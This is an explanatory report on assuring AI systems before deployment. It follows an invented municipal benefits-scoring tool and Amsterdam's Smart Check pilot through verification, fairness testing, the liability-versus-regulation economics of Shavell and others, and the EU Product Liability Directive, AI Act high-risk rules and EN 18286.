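# Quality assurance of AI systems before deployment: security, correct functioning and fairness

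## What does it mean to assure an AI system before deployment?

Assuring an AI system before deployment means checking whether it is secure, works as designed and treats people fairly, and showing the findings to others. The term "assurance" comes from accountancy and had spread to cyber security and quality management before governments applied it to AI.

Much of the public sector's interest in assurance grew out of failures. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts how the Dutch national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and in 2021 the government resigned. Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. People who are wrongly accused can seek redress, meaning compensation or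 correction after the harm. Assurance before deployment is meant to catch the fault before anyone loses income.

### Assurance, testing, audit and approval

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as "measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system", which for AI is its trustworthiness. Measuring means gathering data on how the system performs and documents about its design. Evaluating means comparing those findings with benchmarks from standards or regulators. Communicating can take the form of a report, a dashboard or, eventually, a certificate. Trustworthiness is too vague to test directly. A later government wording, in BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, adds "safe, secure and working as intended". It is more practical to start from particular claims and define assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating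 whether a system has the properties claimed for it.

Assurance can support a negative conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, uses "level of assurance" to mean an auditor's confidence in a conclusion, and notes that an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Testing is narrower than assurance, because it only produces evidence. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) sharply distinguishes testing, evaluation and the decision to deploy. Testers generate data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions, and evaluators judge the data against stated criteria. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, then decides whether to deploy the system, also weighing operational need, cost and schedule. The paper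 covers military AI agents, but a city hall can divide the work in the same way.

An audit examines evidence against criteria fixed beforehand. In the international vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an audit can cover a product or a management system, so an auditor can look at test results or at how an organisation produced them. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment. Assurance, in that paper, also covers the process behind the outcomes and continues through the system's whole life. To interpret the phrase "independently audited", a reader therefore needs to know what the auditor looked at and when.

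Approval is a decision, based on the evidence, by someone with the authority to allow the system into use. For some systems, EU law also requires a conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that the system meets legal requirements. Passing a test does not by itself mean that a system is approved, and approval adds no evidence about the system beyond what the approver examined.

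### An invented benefits tool

A hypothetical city receives 10,000 applications a year for an income benefit. A software company sells the city a tool that gives each application a risk score based on the applicant's form and municipal records. If the score exceeds a threshold, the tool flags the application, and the city withholds payment until an investigator has examined it. The city processes all other applications as usual. Nobody loses a benefit on the tool's output alone, but a wrong flag may leave an applicant with a correct form and an empty bank account waiting weeks for money.

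The company is the provider because it developed the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The city is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. Each applicant is a data subject, a person whose personal data the system processes. So is any partner or child whose details appear on the form. One organisation can be both provider and deployer, for example when a city builds its own tool.

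The split between provider and deployer matters because the provider knows how it built the model, while the deployer knows the applicants and the office. Rules differ on who should check the system. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, analysed 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that the EU places substantial testing duties on providers, whereas the UK documents emphasise public bodies checking their own use.

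The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies for the system, including its conditions of use. Here it might be to help staff choose which new applications to investigate before the first payment, with an investigator reviewing every flag. Tests support claims about that use. If another department used the same scores to reopen the cases of people who already receive the benefit, the tests would provide very little evidence about that use, because those people and their records differ from new applicants and theirs.

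### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that it serves its purpose in the setting where people will use it. The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), which the European Data Protection Supervisor wrote for the EU's own institutions, glosses verification as "Are we building the product correctly?" and validation as "Are we building the right product?" (ISO/IEC apply the same two words to claims: verification to claims about past results, validation to claims about an intended future use.)

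A system can pass verification and fail validation, as an unusually well-documented case from Amsterdam shows. The city designed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. For *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and had the city run tests on its data. According to internal documents, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. It made the aim of avoiding bias measurable by specifying that the model should wrongly flag the same share of each group.

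The first version missed that target badly. The city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and human experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The team then changed how much weight each past case carried in training, and the gap between the two groups nearly vanished. The Pulitzer Center reports that internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, its public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model could judge better than a staff member which applications were worth investigating.

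In 2023 the city tested the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and it was no better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch nationals now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men.

Neither the city nor the journalists described this as passing verification and failing validation, and the description fits imperfectly because the earlier tests used real applications and the reweighting addressed only nationality. Still, the model met the city's target for nationality on the test data but not in use. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, so the threshold for a flag was probably too low. A higher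 threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found no similarly simple explanation for the reversal of the bias. Its analysis was also limited. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it returned only aggregate results, and it could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures.

Assurance can establish whether a system has the properties claimed for it, but approval also depends on the political question of whether a city should want such a system at all. The pilot's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing and refinement, but the official in charge of social affairs, who had the same results, stopped the project in November 2023. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked the city to drop it as early as March 2022, before any live results existed. The council argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent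 and that an algorithm was disproportionate, an objection that no accuracy figure could have answered.

### Checking learned software against a specification

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. If the law bars applicants whose savings exceed a limit, the code contains that limit, and a tester can read it and test amounts just below and just above it. When a learned system is used to decide which cases are worth investigating, nobody writes such a rule. Instead, developers collect past cases, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the recorded outcomes well enough.

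Somebody must still turn the general goal into precise mathematical terms. According to *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, an article built around public-sector procurement checklists, doing this wrongly makes a system behave in unintended ways. The article also describes the difficulty for regulators: "A requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection."

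Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels on them were open to subjective interpretation. These examples were in effect part of the specification, because they defined which answers counted as correct. A tester could measure how well the model reproduced the old judgements, but if caseworkers had been too suspicious of some group, a model that reproduced that bias would score well.

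If a specification requires only a certain overall accuracy, several systems can meet it and still treat the same person differently. Yorke had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, under eight reasonable configurations. Accuracy against human labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the configuration. For another 191 questions, all eight configurations agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' label. These percentages will not carry over to a task as different as scoring benefit applications, but the logical point about specifications applies there too.

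CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) reminds British civil servants that learned systems can also change over time, or do well in the laboratory and fail in real conditions. These systems can still be checked, and for tabular data such as benefit applications, developers can choose models whose workings people can inspect. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, which used 15 known characteristics. The city could see how each one contributed to a score, although this did not show how well the model would perform in the pilot.

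### Security, functioning and fairness

A regulator who wants assurance about the benefits tool needs separate evidence that it works correctly, is secure and is fair. Richard and colleagues likewise list functional performance, security and "differential performance" as distinct dimensions of testing. The three are kept separate because each needs different test data, and a tool can do well on two and still fail on the third.

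Functioning concerns what happens in ordinary use. For the benefits tool, the claim would be that it finds applications with serious errors more reliably than the staff who screen them now, without sending more people to the investigators. The evidence has to come from applications like those the city will receive, including incomplete forms and unusual households, and has to count both the bad applications the tool misses and the good ones it flags. Functioning needs its own test because a tool can be fair in one sense and hard to game without being any use for finding errors. For example, a lottery that flags one application in ten at random would, over time, give each group its proportionate share of flags, and no applicant could learn to evade it, but it would find errors only by chance.

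Security concerns what an adversary can do. Someone might submit trial applications until they learn which answers keep the score under the threshold, then sell that information. An intruder might read applicants' bank details, or tamper with the records of past investigations so that the next version of the model misses a certain kind of fraud. The EDPS's list of security risks includes outputs that disclose training data and leaks through the interfaces that connect a system to other software. Testing with ordinary applications, even thousands of them, will not reveal these weaknesses, because ordinary applicants are not trying to break in. A tool could handle every one of those applications accurately and fairly and still be insecure, so the evidence must come from people who attack it on purpose.

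Fairness concerns how errors are distributed among different people. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 applicants in a year, and 2,000 of the applicants are foreign nationals. If 100 of those wrongly flagged are foreign nationals, the error rate is 5% for both foreign nationals and citizens. If 300 are, 15% of foreign nationals have their payment delayed for no reason, compared with 2.5% of citizens. A test of functioning that counts only total errors would miss this difference, because the total is 500 in both cases, and security testing does not cover it. To detect it, testers must know which group each applicant belongs to, which may be information the tool never uses. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, none of them gender or nationality, and the city found the bias only when it broke the results down by group.

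Fairness also requires more than equal error rates. The EDPS interprets the fairness principle in data protection law as excluding processing that is unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading to the data subject. A tool that delayed payments equally across all groups could still breach this principle if it relied on data that applicants did not know the city would use.

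The evidence for each property is separate, but the properties affect one another. An explanation that helps an applicant contest a flag may also help a fraudster avoid one. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* lists this trade-off among the open technical problems. If an intruder can alter the model after the tests, the results on functioning and fairness no longer apply to the system that decides whose payment is delayed.

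## How does assurance before deployment differ from redress after harm?

Redress begins with someone who has already been harmed. An applicant wrongly flagged by the benefits tool has to suspect a mistake, find out whom to complain to and decide that complaining is worth the effort. The provider, the city or a regulator can start assurance before the tool scores any applications, so nobody has to be harmed first.

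Assurance and redress also require different proof. An applicant who sues must usually prove facts about one past case: that she suffered damage, that the tool was defective or somebody broke a legal duty, and that this caused the damage. Anyone assuring the tool has to support a general claim about future cases, such as that it will wrongly flag no more than 5% of the applicants in any group. The tool can meet this limit and still treat one applicant badly. It can also exceed the limit for years before anyone sues.

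When the facts remain unclear, the side with the burden of proof bears the consequences. If a rule forbids release until the provider has produced evidence, the provider pays for the tests and has to delay release, and applicants whom a good tool would have helped have to wait too. In court, the claimant normally has the burden of proof, so an applicant may receive no compensation if the judge cannot tell whether the tool or a careless investigator held up the payment.

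Only redress can help someone already harmed, such as an applicant who has lost her flat. It can compensate her, release a withheld benefit or correct her record. Assurance before deployment protects people who never learn that they would otherwise have been harmed.

### Shavell's four determinants

Economists have studied this as a choice between liability (the legal duty to pay for harm) and regulation (rules on conduct that apply whether or not harm occurs). A legal duty to test before release is a form of regulation. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identified four considerations that determine which works better.

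First, whoever understands a danger best should decide how much to spend on preventing it. With everyday accidents, that is usually the person creating the danger. An authority, for example, knows little about a particular tree in someone's back garden. With the benefits tool, it is less clear who knows more. The provider knows its own model, but a regulator that has examined many such tools may know more about how they fail.

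The next two concern whether those who cause harm would actually have to pay for it. A company that could cause more harm than its assets would cover has no financial reason to prevent the excess, because it can lose no more than it owns. And many who cause harm never face a claim, because the harm is hard to trace, appears years later or is spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Both problems could apply to a small software company that sells scoring tools to cities.

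The fourth factor, administrative cost, tends to favour liability, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check safe and unsafe products alike. Shavell returned to this point in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012). The advantage shrinks when a single fault produces hundreds of separate claims.

### A worked example

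Suppose a fault in the benefits tool would delay payments to 500 applicants with correct forms. Each would lose 2,000 euros through rent arrears and expensive loans, for a total harm of 1,000,000 euros. Without extra testing, there is a 10% chance that the provider releases the tool with the fault. Extra testing costs 30,000 euros and lowers the chance to 5%, so expected harm falls from 100,000 to 50,000 euros. The testing is worth doing because it gives society a net gain of 20,000 euros.

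If the provider had to compensate every victim in full, it would run the tests without being told to, because spending 30,000 euros on them would save it 50,000 euros in expected compensation. If only 40% of such harms led to a successful claim, the expected saving would fall to 20,000 euros, less than the tests cost, so the provider would not test. Testing would save it money overall only if more than 60% of such harms led to a successful claim. Limited assets have the same effect. A provider that owned only 400,000 euros would also save just 20,000 by testing, even if every victim sued and won.

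A regulator can solve this by requiring every provider to run the tests. But the rule also applies to a second provider, which sells to a smaller city where the same fault would harm 200 people and cost 400,000 euros. Testing there costs 30,000 euros and prevents only 20,000 euros of expected harm, a net loss of 10,000. The regulator would exempt this provider if it knew the figures, but often only the provider knows them.

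Across both providers, the uniform rule still does more good than harm, since it prevents 70,000 euros of expected harm for 60,000 euros of testing. With a success rate of 70%, however, the first provider would save 35,000 euros by testing and so would test voluntarily. The second would rightly not test, and the rule would only make it waste money. The case for compulsory testing therefore depends heavily on how many victims get paid, which nobody knows for benefits tools.

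### Why Shavell's model usually favours using both

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, built the first three considerations into a formal model. A firm spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each further unit of spending achieves less. An accident causes harm h, which differs between firms. Society wants to minimise the total of care and expected harm:

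x + p(x)h

Under liability alone, a firm minimises something smaller. If q is the probability that it gets sued and y is its assets, it chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Because q · min(h, y) is usually less than h, the firm takes too little care. More dangerous firms still take more care than less dangerous ones, up to the point where harm exceeds their assets. Under regulation alone, all firms face a single standard, because the regulator knows the spread of h across firms but not any one firm's h. The regulator sets that standard at the level of care that suits a firm posing the average risk, so low-risk firms spend too much on care and dangerous ones spend too little.

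When regulation and liability both apply, each firm takes the level of care that the standard requires or the level that liability makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. This lets the regulator lower the standard. Under regulation alone, a lower standard would make every firm less careful. When liability also applies, it keeps the dangerous firms above the standard, and the firms that cut back are mostly those that were spending too much on care.

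Shavell's numerical example shows when adding liability to regulation works. Harm is equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best standard under regulation alone requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, the best joint standard drops to $70 and affects only firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. With assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of suit, the best joint standard is $76. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance, it returns to $86.12, because liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard and so adding it to regulation doesn't change any firm's care. If every victim sues and every firm can pay, liability alone gives the ideal result.

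So using the rule and liability together is best between the extremes. In the euro example, liability is at the weak end, because with 40% of claims succeeding, neither provider would test without the rule. Liability would still compensate some victims, a benefit that Shavell's model leaves out because it counts only the costs of care and harm.

The model also assumes that required care reduces accidents. If a mandatory test for an AI system predicts little about how the system behaves in use, p(x) hardly falls and the test mainly adds paperwork. Whether the available tests are good enough is an empirical question that economics cannot settle.

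### Are they substitutes or complements?

Economists had generally treated rules before harm and liability after it as substitutes, and recommended whichever was cheaper to run. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, pointed out that governments very often use both, for example by requiring tests of new medicines and also letting patients sue. They looked for a reason to use both that would hold even if every victim sued and every firm could pay.

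Uncertainty about the law can lead firms to take too much or too little care. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if its care fell below a standard that the court announces after the accident. Extra care therefore reduces both the number of accidents it may have to pay for and the chance that a court will find it careless. If the standard is almost certain, going just beyond it removes nearly all liability, so firms take slightly too much care. If the standard is very unclear, a little more care hardly changes the odds in court, and firms take too little.

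In this model, a minimum safety standard always raises the level of care. Adding one to liability therefore helps where uncertainty makes firms careless, but does harm where liability alone already makes them overcautious. Where both should be used, the minimum should usually be set below the ideal level of care, because fear of liability leads firms to take the remaining care. Shavell reached the same conclusion about the standard from different assumptions.

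Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering, which was then new, as an example of an area where the legal standard is unclear, and car accidents as an example where it is settled. AI tools that screen people look more like genetic engineering in 1987, because courts have decided few cases about them. If so, the model supports some compulsory testing now, but the case for it will weaken once the courts have made clear what they expect.

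### What a person harmed in the EU can claim

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage that defective products cause, regardless of fault. It expressly covers software, including AI systems. According to a European Parliament summary, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer. A city that retrained the benefits model on its own records might therefore count as one.

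According to the law firm Covington (2025), compensation covers psychological harm, property damage of any amount and the loss or corruption of data. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that arise while they control the product, such as a missing security update. To help claimants, a court may presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, and may presume causation if the damage is typical of the defect. It may also presume either one if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

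Although the directive is the law that treats AI most explicitly as a product, it has a serious gap for the benefits applicant. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), it covers harm to people but not lost money. An applicant who suffered only a late payment could not claim, but one who developed a medically recognised psychological illness might. Under the directive's recitals, discrimination and breaches of privacy, two of the harms people most fear from a tool of this kind, do not trigger liability by themselves either.

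The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction changed the date from 9 December in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December. Because the directive does not apply directly, claimants' rights will depend for a while on where they live.

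A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have covered more of the benefits case. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a parliamentary debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members called for a replacement, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Her answer is weak on redress because the Act regulates conduct and gives victims no right to damages. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed interest partly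 to AI agents that caused harm during testing, before commercial release.

Data protection law suits the benefits applicant better. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers material or non-material damage, which can include distress, from a breach of the regulation. The controller, here the city, avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that the claimant must show actual damage as well as a breach, though the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness. The applicant must also identify the breach, such as inaccurate records or unfair processing, and a tool's poor performance alone may not amount to one.

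The AI Act offers two rights that could help her find out what happened. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The authority can investigate the tool but does not award damages. Article 86 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to give people affected by a decision based on it "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It is unclear how much applicants can use Article 86 yet, because it relies on the Act's high-risk category and legislators delayed a core part of the Act in 2026.

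### Mobley v. Workday

Redress can be slow when people deal with each other through an algorithm, as an American lawsuit shows. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to handle job applications. He alleges that its AI recommendations discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs, all over forty, say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were almost always rejected.

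In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) to proceed as a collective action, which people join by opting in. The bar at this stage was low, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes, and the court did not decide whether the software discriminates. Workday later argued that US age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people. Two federal appeals courts had already read the law that way, according to HR Dive, a trade publication. But in June 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported that a federal judge had refused to dismiss the claims.

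Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the latest filings, dated 10 November 2026. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination collective, which Workday wants the court to dissolve. Workday also opposes the plaintiffs' request to represent nationwide classes, which it says would include millions of applicants. It argues that it is a software vendor and made none of the disputed decisions. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

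Workday's arguments, on which the court has not yet ruled, concern things that are hard for a claimant to prove. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the case. It says that employers switch on and configure the features, and that their own recruiters decide whom to reject. According to Workday, applicants reported the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Workday adds that the data the plaintiffs obtained in the case do not include age, so their expert did not analyse it.

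More than three years after Mobley sued, the parties are still arguing about who was scored. A test before release, on applicants of known age, would have measured the difference between age groups before the first rejection. It would have left some questions open, because the provider could not have tested every employer's settings, but both sides could have based their arguments on the result.

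### Test records and approvals in court

Records made for assurance can become evidence for redress. The revised Product Liability Directive lets an injured person ask a court for relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds. Reed Smith therefore advises companies to find out where they keep their design, testing and cybersecurity records and how quickly they can explain them. It also warns that many EU states do not protect in-house lawyers' advice from disclosure. National rules will differ. Covington reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile existing information into new documents, while Finland's only lets them order it to present evidence that already exists.

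This gives a provider an awkward incentive. If it tests the benefits tool for bias and finds some, it has created a document that a claimant may later read out in court. If it never tests, it has nothing to disclose. The directive answers part of the problem by letting courts presume a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence, but a company cannot withhold a test that it never ran. A legal duty to test and keep records closes that gap, and so makes later claims easier to decide as well as preventing some of the harm. (EU law imposes such duties through conformity assessment.)

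Whether passing the required checks protects a provider in court depends on the law and the product. Under the directive, breaking a mandatory safety requirement can lead a court to presume a defect. Meeting the requirements is not a general defence, but a manufacturer is not liable if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. In the United States, the Supreme Court held that federal approval blocks certain lawsuits over medical devices but not over drugs (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009, *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*).

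Schwartzstein and Shleifer defend such protection from damages in some circumstances. Courts make mistakes, so even a company with a safe product risks paying damages, and some companies will stay out of the market. This loss matters if the product benefits society much more than it benefits its maker. In that case, a regulator can examine designs in advance and exempt the ones it finds safe. Where the social benefit is smaller, Schwartzstein and Shleifer would have compliance reduce the damages without removing them. In their model, full protection is clearly right only if regulators never mistake an unsafe design for a safe one. If regulators do make that mistake, the answer depends on whether unsafe designs are still worth having. After Smart Check, nobody could promise such accuracy for benefits tools. A provider fully protected by a flawed approval would also have less reason to look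 for faults the approval had missed.

Liability can produce checks without a regulator if companies insure against it. An insurer that expects to pay for a provider's mistakes has a reason to inspect the product, charge more for a risky one or refuse cover. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began selling boiler inspection and insurance together in 1866. Reed Smith advises companies to review their insurance policies against the new directive's wider scope, including psychological injury and data loss. But insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, so harm that never leads to a claim costs them nothing. If they also lack the data to distinguish careful providers from careless ones, they charge both the same premium, and insurance weakens the incentive that liability was meant to create.

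### Harms that nobody foresees

Critics of prior checks argue that testers can only look for failures that someone has imagined. The benefits tool will meet new kinds of household, changed laws and tired investigators who stop questioning its flags, and no test plan will include them all. These critics think regulators should let systems into use, watch what goes wrong and make those responsible pay. Smart Check lends the argument some support, because the reversal of its bias was found in live applications, not in the tests on old ones.

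But liability handles unforeseeable harm badly too. The threat of damages cannot make a provider guard against something that nobody can imagine. The victim may also go uncompensated, because the Product Liability Directive contains a "development risk" defence, which protects a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Covington lists Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden among the states keeping this defence, while Finland's draft leaves it out. And the Smart Check pilot was itself a check the city made before full deployment, so the case favours better trials at least as much as it favours waiting for lawsuits.

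Many kinds of harm are foreseeable even if nobody knows whether a given tool will cause them, and some cannot be redressed afterwards. Compensation cannot return a tenancy to someone evicted while her benefit was under investigation. Other victims never find out that they have a claim. Kolstad and colleagues suggested relying on regulation alone where a loss is spread across many people and is so small for each that they may not notice it. Discrimination can stay hidden even when the loss is large. If the benefits tool wrongly flags foreign nationals more often than citizens, a foreign national whose payment is late would need the results for thousands of other applicants to discover that her nationality had anything to do with it.

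## What does the law require a developer to show before release?

In the European Union, a company will have to show that a high-risk AI system meets a list of legal requirements before releasing it. For most kinds of system, the company itself will judge whether its system meets them. The rules are in the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The stage that covers the benefits tool was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. So no provider of such a tool has had to go through the procedure yet.

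The EU AI Act uses the same method as EU product law for toys and lifts. Legislators write general safety requirements, standards bodies work out the technical details, and the manufacturer declares before sale that the product complies. The Act applies this method to software that affects people's rights, where compliance is harder to measure than the strength of a lift cable.

### Is the benefits tool high-risk?

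The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. The first is by being a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside assessment under the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, as many medical devices do. The second is by having an intended purpose that appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as biometrics, hiring, policing and access to public services.

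Annex III of the Act (European Union, 2024) lists systems that public authorities use "to evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits", or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The company would have a weak argument if it claimed that its tool only picks applications for an investigator to read and doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility. The Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) mention systems that help determine whether people are legitimately entitled to a benefit, and a flag delays the payment. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft guidelines also state that having a human in the loop does not change a system's classification.

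The company could also call its tool fraud detection, but Annex III exempts fraud detection only in the entry on credit scoring, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains. Article 6(3) also exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a preparatory task. This exemption excludes any system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate them. A risk score based on an applicant's form and municipal records almost certainly counts as profiling. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasoning before release and register the system, and an authority can ask to see the reasoning.

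The tool is therefore very probably high-risk. Some doubt remains because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission was consulting on the draft until 23 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

### Requirements for the system

Articles 8 to 15 set out the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 8 ties the other requirements to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, so the company has to meet them only for first-time applications in a city office.

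| Article | Subject | What the provider of the benefits tool has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify foreseeable harms, including those from likely misuse, reduce them, and test the tool against limits set beforehand |
| 10 | Data | Train and test on data that represent the applicants and the setting, and examine the data for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Write it before release and keep it up to date |
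| 12 | Logs | Make the tool record events automatically, so that someone can later trace a flag |
| 13 | Information for the deployer | Tell the city how accurate the tool is, where it is known to fail and how to use it |
| 14 | Human oversight | Design the tool so that investigators can understand its scores, override them and avoid trusting them too readily |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of each and keep it up throughout the tool's life |

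These articles cover functioning, security and fairness but give almost no numbers. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy but does not define that level for a benefits tool. Article 9 requires the company to test against metrics and thresholds it has defined in advance, which at least stops it from choosing a threshold after seeing the results. The company could promise to wrongly flag no more than 5% of any group, or 8%. Either way, it would have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the people who bear that risk have no say in the figure.

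Two provisions make the evidence easier to produce. Article 4a lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions to look for bias. If the system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, meeting that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

### The quality management system

Article 17 requires the company to have a quality management system, with written procedures for design, for testing before, during and after development, for handling data, for monitoring the tool in use and for reporting serious incidents. The company must also state who is responsible for each of these. Because test results describe only one version of the tool, the procedures are meant to ensure that the company tests the next version too. They are also meant to ensure that a complaint from a city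 reaches someone who can correct the model.

Article 17 makes the required effort proportionate to the provider's size, so a small software company needs less paperwork than a large one. The 2026 regulation also lets small and medium-sized companies meet some elements in a simplified way, an option the original Act gave only to firms with fewer than ten employees. Companies with partner or linked enterprises cannot use this option.

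### Harmonised standards and EN 18286

Providers can choose how to meet Article 17, but following a harmonised standard is safer. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees then has to show what is wrong, whereas a provider that used its own method has to justify that method first.

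CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have produced the first standard for the Act, EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as applicable to any sector and part of a wider suite of standards. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the two bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal.

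Many companies already hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, but these do not give the same presumption. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that in May 2024 the Commission's AI Office took the view that the standard did not fully match the Act. According to a comparison by BSI (2026), the British standards body, neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 9001, the general quality standard, covers reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 does address data management, but through controls that an organisation can choose to leave out. BSI sells standards and certification, so it gains if companies decide they need a new standard, but these gaps are easy to check against Article 17.

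Complying with EN 18286 can show that the company manages its work properly, but not that the tool wrongly flags few enough people. Showing that would take standards for Articles 9 to 15, which CEN and CENELEC were still drafting when EN 18286 came out in July. Those standards cover risk management, datasets, bias, cybersecurity, accuracy, robustness, logging, transparency and human oversight. Without them, a provider working on the benefits tool had no official text on what test results would be good enough, only one on how to organise the testing.

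The people who draft a standard may eventually decide how to measure bias or what accuracy to report, questions that legislators left open. This worries Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying. It complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that industry dominates the drafting and that too much of it happens in secret. The European Commission answered the complaint in February 2026, and in April the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked whether the Commission could require more openness from the standards bodies.

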